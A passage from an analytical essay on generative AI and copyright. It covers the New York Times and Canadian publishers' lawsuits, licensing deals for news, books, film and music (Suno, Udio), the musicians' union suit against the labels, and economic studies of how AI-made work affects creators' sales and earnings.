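OpenAI replied that the word-for-word copying was a rare bug and that the Times had manipulated its prompts to cause it. That is a reasonable objection to using the examples as evidence of how people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's later search of real conversations in the authors' case found very little copying. The objection is weaker against the claim that the models contain the articles, because even with a manipulated prompt, a model could hardly produce hundreds of exact words of a particular article without having learned them.

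In April 2025 Stein let the main copyright claims continue, including the claim that the companies had contributed to their users' infringement. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* has since made such claims harder to win. The main question before Stein now is fair use, and OpenAI filed its arguments on it in September 2026.

The Ross ruling helps the Times most with its complaint about summaries. OpenAI offers some of the newspaper's readers a product that answers questions about current news, which serves much the same purpose as a newspaper. But the Times needs to show that the summaries take its wording or structure as well as its facts. In a related suit, another New York judge ruled in November 2025 that publishers could pursue this theory against the AI company Cohere, whose summaries allegedly followed their articles very closely.

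The newspaper has a less certain case on training alone. It can cite existing licensing deals for news and the Texaco ruling, but OpenAI will say that training a general model is far more transformative than what Ross did.

### The Canadian publishers and paywalls

In October 2026 a group of Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic. According to Mills, they accuse the company of copyright infringement and of circumventing technological protections, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. A publisher may have a claim against someone who bypasses its paywall, whatever that person does with the articles.

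A developer might lose on this claim even if its training was lawful, because several courts have held that fair use does not excuse breaking a digital lock. A publisher can also ask for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without having registered its articles with the US Copyright Office, which a foreign newspaper is unlikely to have done. If a court counted each article separately, damages for bypassing a paywall for 100,000 articles would be at least $20 million.

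The hard part of such a claim is showing that there was a lock. Many websites rely on a robots.txt file, a short list of pages that automated programs are asked to avoid. In December 2025 Stein dismissed a circumvention claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI because the file is only a request and doesn't stop anyone who ignores it. The Canadian publishers will need evidence of something stronger, such as a login that Anthropic's software bypassed.

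Their suit also fits Hogg and Garcia's complaint about the word "theft". If the wrong was breaking through a paywall, Anthropic could avoid it in future by buying a subscription, which would cost far less than a training licence. A win of this kind would do nothing for people who publish their work without a paywall, including most illustrators, who need public portfolios to find clients.

### Newspapers as advertisers, plaintiffs and sellers

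The Times ran the campaign's ads, and its publisher endorsed them, while the paper was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. It had also sued the AI search company Perplexity the month before the campaign launched. Yet in May 2025 it had agreed to license its articles to Amazon for use in AI, including training.

Other publishers have also licensed their work to one AI company and sued another. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, licensed its papers to OpenAI in May 2024, and its subsidiary Dow Jones sued Perplexity five months later. *The Atlantic* and Vox Media both had deals with OpenAI when they joined the suit against Cohere. The *Guardian* joined that suit and announced a deal with OpenAI in the same week.

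A publisher can consistently support the artists' statement, which asks AI companies to license work, while selling to one company and suing another for not paying. Ordinary businesses also sell to customers and sue people who take goods without paying.

The combination gives publishers a financial interest in how the public sees the dispute. The campaign's ads could pressure companies the Times is suing, and signs that licensing is normal make its articles easier to sell. Publishers also have a reason to sign deals even for modest sums, because the contracts can serve as evidence in court of a market for training data. OpenAI can respond that many news deals also pay for showing current articles to users, so they are weak evidence of the price of training alone.

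The same interest makes newspapers imperfect allies for artists. A judge could rule for the Times because ChatGPT's summaries draw readers away, or because a crawler got past the paper's paywall, and neither result would give a novelist or a session musician a claim. A settlement could also end the paper's lawsuit before Stein rules on fair use, as Anthropic's settlement ended the authors' case before an appeal. Other creators would then still not know whether the law requires the kind of payment the Times had received.

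## Whether licensing can work and who gets the money

AI companies have bought many licences without waiting for the courts. Since mid-2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have signed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars with news publishers, Reddit and others, as Sag noted in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025). So developers and large copyright owners can agree on a price. But many of the people who made the work had no say in the deals and still don't know what they will earn.

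### News, books and film

The table lists some of the best-known deals outside music. The two newspaper prices come from reports in the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns.

| Deal | Price | What the AI company could do | Could creators refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Show articles in answers and use them to improve its products | No, for staff writers |
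| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Train models, and show summaries and short excerpts | No, for staff writers |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft, May 2024 | $10 million at first, then yearly payments until 2027 | Use academic books and articles to improve AI systems | No |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, November 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years | Train models, with limits on how much they may quote | Yes |
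| Lionsgate and Runway, September 2024 | Not public | Build a video model for the studio's own use | No public offer of a choice |
| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 | Licence fee not public; Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI | Let users make videos with more than 200 characters | The deal left out actors' faces and voices |

Staff journalists rarely get to decide whether their work is licensed, because their employer owns what they write. Amazon's payments come to about 1% of the Times's yearly revenue, which helps but wouldn't make up for losing many subscribers.

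Trade authors usually keep their copyrights, and HarperCollins asked each one for permission, offering $2,500, half of Microsoft's fee. The writer Daniel Kibblesmith published the offer and called it "abominable", and the Authors Guild thought half was far too much for the publisher to keep. Those authors could refuse, but Taylor & Francis's scholarly authors often sign over their copyrights to get published. Some complained that nobody had told them about the publisher's deal with Microsoft. Microsoft's full fee of $5,000 per HarperCollins book is higher than the $3,109 per book in the Anthropic settlement, although the settlement payment was not for a licence.

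Neither film deal has gone well. Lionsgate gave Runway access to a library of more than 20,000 films and television titles. A year later, TheWrap reported that the project was struggling, partly because the library was too small to build a good video model. Disney's agreement with OpenAI collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora, the video app it covered. If one studio's films are not enough, a developer needs licences from several studios, and each can hold out for a higher price.

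### Suno and Udio

The music deals are the best test of the campaign's remedy because they cover companies that the labels had sued for training without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio on November 19 and with Suno a few days later. As of September 2026, Universal was still suing Suno, and Sony had settled with neither company.

Nobody has published the licence prices. Universal's artists would receive money from both the settlement and the new licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025), but the amounts and the method of dividing them are secret. Complete Music Update noted in January that musicians' groups around the world were increasingly criticising the major labels for this secrecy.

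Udio is building a closed app called Starstruck, where fans will make covers, remixes and new songs based on the work of artists who have opted in. Rightsholders are to receive a royalty each time a fan creates something, according to Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*. The app had not launched by September. It will compete with Spotify, which agreed with Universal in May 2026 to sell AI covers and remixes as an extra for its paying subscribers. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* put their number at more than 290 million.

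Suno's licensed product is already on sale. On September 9, 2026, Suno launched its v6 models and retired all earlier ones, as it had agreed to in the Warner settlement. It trained v6 from scratch on Warner's music and on data about which of two generated songs users preferred, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). At launch, it was adding music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe, a distributor that had refused to handle Suno-made songs as recently as April. Suno shares revenue with the rightsholders but won't disclose the terms.

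Artists have some choice under Warner's deal with Suno. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said that artists and songwriters could opt in to the use of their "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. That list covers what appears in a generated song but not the use of an artist's recordings for training, so a singer could keep her voice out of other people's songs while Suno's model still learned from her albums. Suno uses the term "phase two" for products built around particular artists, who would choose to take part and get paid.

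The deals have also come with some limits on output. Suno now caps how many songs subscribers can download each month and has committed to watermarking, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reported. This partly addresses the worry that licensed models would produce slop as freely as unlicensed ones. Warner expects its AI licences to contribute "materially" to the growth of its streaming revenue from October 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue*.

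Suno is therefore good evidence that an AI company can switch to licences, but weaker evidence that it could have started with them. It passed $300 million in yearly revenue by February 2026, seven months before it released v6, with models trained on recordings it had not licensed. That success gave it users and money to offer the labels. Universal and Sony sued Suno again within days of v6's launch, arguing that it had found a roundabout way to train the new models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno says v6 contains no data from either label.

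### Ways to license at scale

All of these are direct deals negotiated between one owner and one developer. Other ways to license creative work differ mainly in who sets the price and who can refuse.

| Model | Who sets the price | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | The owner and the developer | Either of them; a creator who isn't the owner needs a right in her contract |
| Collective licence | A society and the developer, or sometimes a court if they disagree | The society; a creator can usually stay out of it |
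| Statutory licence | Legislators or a tribunal | No owner can refuse |
| Levy | Legislators or a tribunal | No owner can refuse, and companies must pay whether or not they use a particular work |

Under a collective licence, thousands of creators give their rights to a society, which signs one contract for all of them and divides the money. An illustrator doesn't have to pay a lawyer, and the developer doesn't have to negotiate with each creator separately. The Swedish music society STIM launched such a licence for AI companies in September 2025. A year earlier, the German society GEMA had proposed charging music generators 30% of their net income.

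A collecting society can't make a developer sign a licence if the developer believes it owes nothing. Germany's GEMA had to sue Suno, and won in Munich on July 31, 2026. Danish and Canadian societies have also sued Suno. Some countries allow extended collective licences, which cover creators who never joined a society unless they object. These licences cover nearly all creators, but they are close to an opt-out rule.

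A statutory licence, the compulsory kind that the campaign rejects, removes the need to negotiate. Under the one for internet and satellite radio, three government-appointed judges set the rate if the parties can't agree. Congress fixed the split at 50% to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to session musicians and backing singers, so performers get a share regardless of their contracts with the label.

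Legislators can also impose a levy, which is a charge on a product or a company's revenue. Since 1992, American law has imposed a 2% levy on digital audio recorders to compensate musicians for home copying. An AI levy could work without anyone knowing exactly which works a model had trained on. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the money, and a composer who objects to AI on principle could only accept or refuse her share.

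Neither statutory licences nor levies have much political support in the United States. The campaign wants a free market, AI companies don't want to be required to pay, and the Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. According to Newstex's *Can statutory licensing fix the AI content crisis?*, the administration got Indonesia to promise in trade talks that it would not make technology companies pay for news.

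### What one recording might earn

An example with assumed but roughly realistic figures for music shows why large catalogues gain most. Suppose a generator earns $300 million a year, about what Suno earned, and pays 30% of it (the share GEMA asked for) to rightsholders, or $90 million. If it trains on 30 million recordings and pays the same for each, a recording earns $3 a year, so a rightsholder would need a large catalogue to earn much.

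| Assumed yearly payment | Assumed number of recordings | Per recording | Independent singer who owns 20 | Label that owns 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 30 million | $3 | $60 | $3 million |
| $900 million | 30 million | $30 | $600 | $30 million |
| $90 million | 3 million | $30 | $600 | $30 million |
| $90 million | 300 million | $0.30 | $6 | $300,000 |

The label always gets 50,000 times as much as the singer, which is fair in a sense, since it owns 50,000 times as many recordings. But the cost of collecting the money can exceed what the singer receives. If it takes $100 of her time and money to register her songs, prove that she owns them and check the statements, she loses $40 in the first row. The label could spend $100,000 on lawyers and still keep $2.9 million.

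A bigger payment helps both of them, and so does training on fewer recordings, as in the third row. But it is hard to design a scheme that includes everyone and pays them enough to notice. A developer that wants only three million recordings will probably buy them from a few big companies, and the singer may not be in the collection. If the scheme covers every amateur who has uploaded a song, as in the last row, she is included but earns $6.

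Actual payments will not be equal. Udio's plan to pay for each fan creation would favour popular songs, so a singer with one big hit could do well without a large catalogue. Owners can also ask for more than the average if a developer needs their music, and Universal is more likely to be in that position than a singer with 20 songs.

### "Human Made, Human Paid"

Musicians who own no recordings depend on what their unions can get from the labels. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a founding member of the Human Artistry Campaign, alleges that Universal and Warner have licensed thousands of its members' recordings to AI companies without paying or crediting the players. It sued the two companies on June 5, 2026, and filed its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) on July 24. It did not sue Sony, which has no deal with either generator.

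The claim rests on a clause about "new uses" in the union's contract with the labels, versions of which date back to the 1940s. If a label uses a recording for a purpose that the contract doesn't cover, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned under the union agreement for that other purpose if they had recorded for it. For some uses, such as video games, the contract sets a percentage of the licence fee instead. The label must also tell the union which recordings it has licensed, to whom and for what.

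The labels answer that the clause does not set a price for AI. Warner Music Group (2026) told the court that the current contract dates from March 2023, before Suno and Udio existed, and that the clause "merely points to other agreements". No union agreement covers AI training, so Warner says it owes nothing. It added that the musicians own no copyright in the recordings and accused the union of asking a judge for what it should negotiate. Universal makes the same argument. Its spokesperson also said that its licences ensure artists and songwriters get paid, and that it would keep working with the union in the contract talks.

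At a hearing on July 21, the union's lawyer conceded that no agreement sets a rate for AI. But Judge Edgardo Ramos also asked Universal why it shouldn't pay the people who made the music. Universal's lawyer agreed with the judge's summary that the musicians might be entitled to something and that the company had to meet with them to settle the amount. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit* reported the exchange from a transcript.

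The union has since argued that existing rates do cover part of what the AI companies do. Its contract has a rate for sampling, in which a producer puts part of one recording into another, and AI-made songs may end up on streaming services or in films, which have their own rates. The union also argues that the duty to give notice is a separate obligation. In a brief described in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, it said that the labels' reading would let a company avoid liability for failing to give notice by never giving it.

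The labels probably have the better argument about payment, since the clause bases the fee on another agreement and the union admits that no such agreement exists. It is also strange to call training a model "sampling". The union's case for notice looks stronger. Warner says the duty to give notice applies only to uses that already have a rate, but the union can hardly negotiate a rate for a new use it hasn't been told about. Even a list of the licensed recordings would help the union in the talks.

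The labels are in an awkward position whatever the judge decides. In 2024 they told two courts that AI songs would "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists". Now they tell session musicians that the existing rules don't require payment for this new use, which is roughly what AI developers had told the labels. The comparison is not exact, because the labels own copyrights and the musicians have only a contract. But it supports the critics' warning that a right to license can enrich companies without helping the artists on whose behalf they asked for it.

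On October 20, 2026, the American Federation of Musicians launched a public campaign, two weeks before contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume. The union's *Human Made Human Paid* demands consent, credit and compensation, with the slogan "If AI learns, we should earn!" Under these demands, musicians could approve or refuse the use of their performances for training, and would get a share of fees and royalties (Houghton, 2026, *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*). The union says it isn't against the technology. Its president, Tino Gagliardi, said the labels "cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry".

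Pay is probably the easiest of these demands for the labels to accept. If every player had a right to refuse, one violinist in a string section could block the licensing of a whole album. A fixed percentage for session players, like the one in the radio licence, would avoid that problem. By the end of November there was no public sign of a ruling or a new contract.

### The "licensing mirage"

Derek Slater, a technology policy consultant who worked on Google's public policy team from 2007 to 2022, predicted much of this five months before the first major-label settlement. In *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* (2025), he argued that licences would neither stop AI from replacing artists nor pay them much.

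Slater argues that requiring licences would change who gets paid for training material but wouldn't protect artists from being replaced. Artists say that developers can build good models from licensed work. If that's true, a company that wants to replace an illustrator will do so with a licensed model. A record label could even train a model on its own catalogue and hire fewer musicians.

Slater's argument is mostly right. Suno's v6, for example, makes songs as readily as the models it replaced. But Slater understates what owners can do with a right to refuse. Udio's users will have to work within a closed app, and Suno's can download only a limited number of songs. These limits don't directly save jobs, but they may slow the spread of AI songs to services where people listen to human ones. A fee also makes AI work a little more expensive. The next section covers how much replacement is happening.

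Slater uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to estimate what artists could earn from licensing. Its developers trained it on more than two billion images, and Stability AI, the company that sold it, was worth about $1 billion. If the owners had sold the company and given artists all the money, each image would have earned about 50 cents, once. The calculation gives photographers good reason to doubt that they could live on training fees. It is less useful for authors, because Stability was a young company when it reached that value and images are unusually numerous. HarperCollins's authors got $2,500 a book, about 5,000 times the 50 cents per image.

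Slater expects most of the money to go to media companies with big catalogues and to technology companies whose users have already given them a licence to whatever they upload. For example, a social network may be able to train on the pictures a photographer has posted, or sell access to them, without asking her again. Sag similarly argues that deals are feasible only with large, concentrated owners and can't supply the amount of text that leading language models need.

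Slater would rather help creators in other ways, such as collective bargaining, limits on AI imitations of people, action against media monopolies, and taxes that pay for the arts. Several of these would help people whom licences don't. But collective bargaining can also work alongside licensing. The musicians' union, for example, is bargaining for a share of the money that Universal and Warner get for their licences.

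Slater's objection is therefore strong against the claim that licensing will protect creative jobs, but only partly answers the claim that creators should get paid. It doesn't address the view that artists should be able to refuse to have their work used for training.

### Small developers

A licensing rule could also hurt small AI companies. Slater calls licences a potential barrier to competition, as OpenAI did in its advice to the British government. The size of the barrier depends on the form of the payment.

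A flat fee per work would be the hardest to pay. Licensing all 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement for three years at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 each would cost about $2.4 billion. A few companies could afford that, but a start-up or a university could not. However, no developer has to license that many books, and one that did would expect a discount.

Paying a share of revenue is much easier for new companies, because a company with no sales owes little or nothing. Suno's deals include revenue sharing, and GEMA has proposed a percentage rate. Copyright owners may still ask for a minimum payment in advance, which would be harder for new companies to afford.

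A percentage doesn't help a developer that can't get a licence at all. Universal has licensed Udio and Spotify while suing Suno, and Suno accuses Universal and Sony of using "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. Suno has a stake in the dispute, and it had copied the labels' recordings before complaining about their terms. But a new music generator would have to persuade at least some of the three major labels, which now have partners whose business it might threaten. A statutory licence would take away the labels' power to refuse. Small developers therefore have a better reason to support one than the largest AI companies, which can already afford direct deals.

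Small developers can also train on material that is free to use. In 2025 the non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners released a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained models on it that performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of similar size. That could be enough for a start-up that needs only a modest language model. A music start-up would have far less to train on, because most recordings are still under copyright.

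The deals that larger companies are signing now may also affect small developers and small creators. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices, contract terms and middlemen's fees in the first agreements for news will be difficult to change once they become normal. Similarly, if the labels' first AI licences for music make it standard to keep terms secret and give session players no fixed share, the musicians' union will find it harder to change those practices in later licences.

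## Whether AI output takes work and income from creators

The campaign's economic case rests partly on licence fees. Its members also say that AI-made songs, books and pictures take customers away from the people whose work trained the models. Uploads of AI material are easier to count than how often people choose it or whether artists earn less as a result, but they are the weakest evidence of lost income. People may not choose the uploaded material, and even if they do, artists may not earn less.

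### Uploads and plays

The French streaming service Deezer announced in October that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that on peak days they make up more than half of all the music delivered to it (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). In the spring the share was about 44%, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

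AI tracks get only 1–3% of the streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudulent streams usually come from bots that someone runs to collect royalties. If the 85% rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer. The company withholds royalties from streams it identifies as fraudulent, so AI tracks probably take very little money from musicians there.

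Deezer's software detects AI-generated tracks by looking for signatures that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. It works best when the company has examples of a generator's output, so it may miss tracks from generators it hasn't seen. Deezer also sells the software to other companies, which gives it a reason to draw attention to the problem.

The share of listening is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. AI tracks may have more listeners on services that don't exclude them. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track isn't much, but 74% of the streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none.

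Books show a similar gap between supply and use. Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), the economists who produced those figures, found AI text in more than half of 2025 releases. People used these books less than others, mostly because of who published them rather than because AI had made a given author's books less popular. Some of the additional books found a modest readership.

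Reimers and Waldfogel identified AI text with a commercial detector, Pangram. A book that "contains" AI text may still be largely human work, so the figure doesn't mean that machines wrote half of Amazon's new books. The figure could also be too low, because a model can be trained to write prose that Pangram almost never detects.

### Imitating fifty authors

That weakness in the detector emerged in an experiment on whether readers prefer AI prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and George Saunders, who signed the campaign's statement. Each excerpt could be up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got the same instructions as the humans: 20 samples of the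 author's work, a description of the style, and an outline of what should happen in the excerpt.

Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in writing.

In a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and trained a separate version of ChatGPT on each author. They excluded from the training data the passages that the writers and models had to imitate, and checked that the output didn't copy the books word for word. After this training, the experts' verdict was reversed.

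| Readers and question | Chose AI: model with instructions only (converted from odds ratios) | Chose AI: model trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers: closer to the author's style | about 29% | 74% |
| MFA readers: better written | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | about 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | about 57% | 70% |

The study's odds ratios look more dramatic than these percentages. The experts' ratio of 8.16 for style, for instance, means that they chose the AI excerpt about three times as often as the human one, not eight times. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from the models that were only given instructions, but 3% of those from the specially trained models. The extra training seems to have removed the clichés that made the AI text detectable.

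Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, while the MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning the raw text into a coherent novel, which could cost far more.

This is striking evidence for the campaign, but it is easy to overstate. The readers compared an AI imitation of Atwood with a human one, not with a passage by Atwood herself, and a talented young novelist may write better in her own style than in someone else's. Readers also buy novels for their plot and characters, which can't be judged from 450 words. On the other hand, the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better without special training.

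The experiment casts doubt on Judge Chhabria's expectation, in the authors' case against Meta, that well-known authors would be relatively safe, because a distinctive voice is easier to imitate than he may have assumed. Fans of a famous author may still insist on books the author wrote, but the study couldn't test this because its readers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each passage.

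### When people know it's AI

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed to tell AI songs from a human one.

People are much less keen when asked about AI directly. In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, conducted by the polling company Ipsos, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Of all respondents, 69% thought it threatened artists' livelihoods, though this figure measures public opinion rather than what has happened to musicians. Michigan Public reports that interest in AI music fell between May and November in a survey by the data company Luminate.

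Labelling AI work might protect human artists if people act on what they tell pollsters, but they may not, especially if the AI version is cheaper. In the one market where economists have good data on labelled AI work, customers bought a great deal of it.

### Stock pictures

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large website where businesses, bloggers and journalists buy ready-made pictures. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it barred AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. The exception let the economists compare 1,445 search terms such as "tennis ball", where AI pictures could appear, with 395 brand names such as Starbucks, where they could not. They attributed the difference between the two groups' later trends to AI.

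In the newest estimates, from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), total sales rose by 82% in the markets open to AI, while sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28% and the number of artists selling them fell by 29%. Buyers had more pictures to choose from and average quality rose, so the market as a whole did well, but existing artists were worse off.

The site charges the same price for every picture and pays the artist 33%, so a 28% fall in sales means roughly 28% less income from pictures made without AI. But the number of artists fell by almost the same proportion, which suggests that those who stayed sold about as much as before on average. The artists who left seem to have borne most of the loss, though some of them may have switched to making AI images.

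The comparison is imperfect because the two markets were quite different before the change, even if their trends had been similar. Buyers took 82% of new brand pictures and only 24% of the others. Some photographers may also have switched from subjects like tennis balls to brands like Starbucks, which would distort the comparison. The sizes of the effects are uncertain too. The 2025 paper put the growth in total sales at 39%, less than half the newer estimate, though its figure for the fall in non-AI artists, 23%, was much closer to the new one.

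Goldberg and Lam also found that pictures of people held up better than pictures of things. They suggest this may be because pictures of people require a signed release from the model, which distinguishes human-made photographs from AI images.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Sales figures like these are rare, so other researchers have looked at how much artists publish. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses tens of millions of posts on Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime-style art. On October 3, 2022, an American company released NovelAI, an image generator that was very good at this style. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were, because the software struggled to keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. The site relies mainly on artists to declare their use of AI and runs its own detector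 as a check.

The economists therefore used comic artists as a comparison group for illustrators. Among artists who didn't use AI, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3% for illustrators who linked to websites where they sold their work. Illustrations also got fewer bookmarks. Artists on Pixiv turn attention into paid subscriptions and commissions, but the study didn't measure their earnings.

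Kim and colleagues found that uploads fell most among artists who drew characters that AI users were also generating in large numbers. This suggests that competition was at least part of the cause, though some illustrators might also have stopped posting out of anger or fear. The most affected artists adapted by drawing from more franchises. Someone who had drawn only Pokémon, for example, might start drawing Naruto too.

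The larger effect on people who sell their work fits the campaign's prediction that creators will stop producing when they can't afford to continue. But 10% or even 14% is much smaller than the collapse that the coalition's press release describes. The evidence so far on book authors goes against the prediction. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already publishing before language models spread have kept up their output of books without AI text. In another version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel made the stronger claim that AI "has not displaced" these authors. However, authors can keep publishing while selling fewer copies.

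### Freelancers and employees

Freelancers are easier to study than most creators because freelancing websites record their jobs and pay. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarises a study of one of these sites, Upwork. After the release of ChatGPT and the main image generators in 2022, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to them had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings than those in less exposed occupations. These gaps were larger for experienced freelancers.

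A separate study, summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), counted job advertisements instead. Those for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with more manual work, and those for image creation fell by 17%. These declines look larger than the fall in earnings, but the studies measured different things, and fewer advertisements don't reduce everyone's income equally.

Of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 16 said that AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human workers, and 13 of those 16 used AI themselves. One graphic designer said that AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that once took three to five days. Thirty interviews are too few to measure lost income, but they show why calling people either users or victims of AI can be misleading.

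The results differ when researchers include employees. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, used American government data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much language models could help with the work. His article *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* gives exposure scores of 0.70 for composers and music directors and 0.04 for dancers. He found no clear fall in earnings among the more exposed artists. Their employment grew more slowly in 2023 on some measures, but not consistently.

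Their working hours rose more clearly than their earnings, so some of them may be earning less per hour, although Makridis suggests other explanations, such as a delay before new ways of working bring benefits. His measure covers language models, so it may miss much of the effect of image generators on illustrators. The data end in 2024, before several generations of much better models were released.

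These results can all be true. A company can stop buying logos from freelancers this week, but it usually takes longer to cut its designers' salaries. National averages can also hide losses among people who do small, standardised jobs. The 28% fall on the stock picture site is not an estimate for artists in general, and Makridis's results are not evidence that freelance illustrators are unharmed.

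### What trade bodies report

The largest figures in the debate come from surveys and forecasts, often by organisations that represent creators. In January 2026 the Association of Photographers, a British trade body, published a survey in which 58% of respondents said they had lost commissions to generative AI, according to cizucu (2026). The average loss was about £35,000 a year, yet the photographers' average income had risen slightly.

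Both could be true if photographers found other work, or if the photographers who earned least had left the profession and so didn't answer the survey. It is also hard for a photographer to know why a client didn't call. An earlier survey of illustrators fits the stock picture results. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reported that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but shrinking for part-timers.

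Campaigners also quote forecasts, which don't measure money that artists have already lost. Deezer cites a forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of royalty collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25% of music creators' revenues, or up to €4 billion, are "at risk" by 2028. Collecting societies would receive new income if AI companies had to buy licences, and Deezer took part in the study. UNESCO, which has no such stake, also projects significant losses for artists by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026).

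### The same competition from a licensed model

There is fairly good evidence that generative AI takes sales and commissions from some creators. But none of the market studies compares licensed models with unlicensed ones, so they provide no evidence against Slater's argument that a licensed model could replace the same artists. Goldberg and Lam compare markets that allow AI pictures with markets that don't, and Kim and colleagues compare art that AI can imitate easily with art that it can't. The lack of a comparison between licensed and unlicensed models also makes the studies hard to use in court, since Chhabria's approach to market dilution requires evidence of how much worse a model would be without the authors' books.

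Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest to providing such evidence, because they found that training a model on an author's complete works made a large difference. They argue that this kind of training shouldn't count as fair use if the model then imitates the author. But the ordinary models in their experiment had probably already learned from many copyrighted books, so the results don't show how well a model would write if it had learned from none. The amount of an author's work made no clear difference to the results, so having published little doesn't protect an author much.

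A licence could still reduce competition by making AI more expensive, as Marketing Science Institute's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?* argues in a summary of Goldberg and Lam's work. The effect would probably be small for most users. NovelAI's image generator costs as little as $10 a month. If its maker had to pay rightsholders 30% of its revenue, the share that Germany's GEMA asked of music generators, and passed the whole cost on, the price would rise to about $14. Few people would switch to hiring an illustrator because of a $4 increase.

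A per-book fee could matter more when someone wants to imitate one author. At the $5,000 per book that Microsoft paid HarperCollins, a licence for ten novels would cost $50,000, far more than $81. But a publisher that used the model for three new books would still pay less than the MFA writers would charge. The author could also refuse to sell a licence, which would stop lawful imitations based on her own books but wouldn't stop a model trained on other authors' books from writing similar thrillers.

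Payments might be too small to compensate people for the work they lose. In an example from Goldberg and Lam, a stock photographer gets about $1 a month for each picture that a customer uses. Slater's generous estimate for Stable Diffusion was about 50 cents per picture, paid to artists once. A photographer who lost a single sale of each picture would therefore be worse off even after the payment. People who lose work may also own nothing to license, like a session musician whose part a producer now generates with AI.

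Training itself seems to cause one kind of harm. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that photographers upload less once their pictures become training data. Some might have kept uploading if a developer had first asked and paid them. That is a reason to want licences even if AI pictures take no customers from anyone, and it fits the campaign's complaint about permission much better than its warning about jobs.

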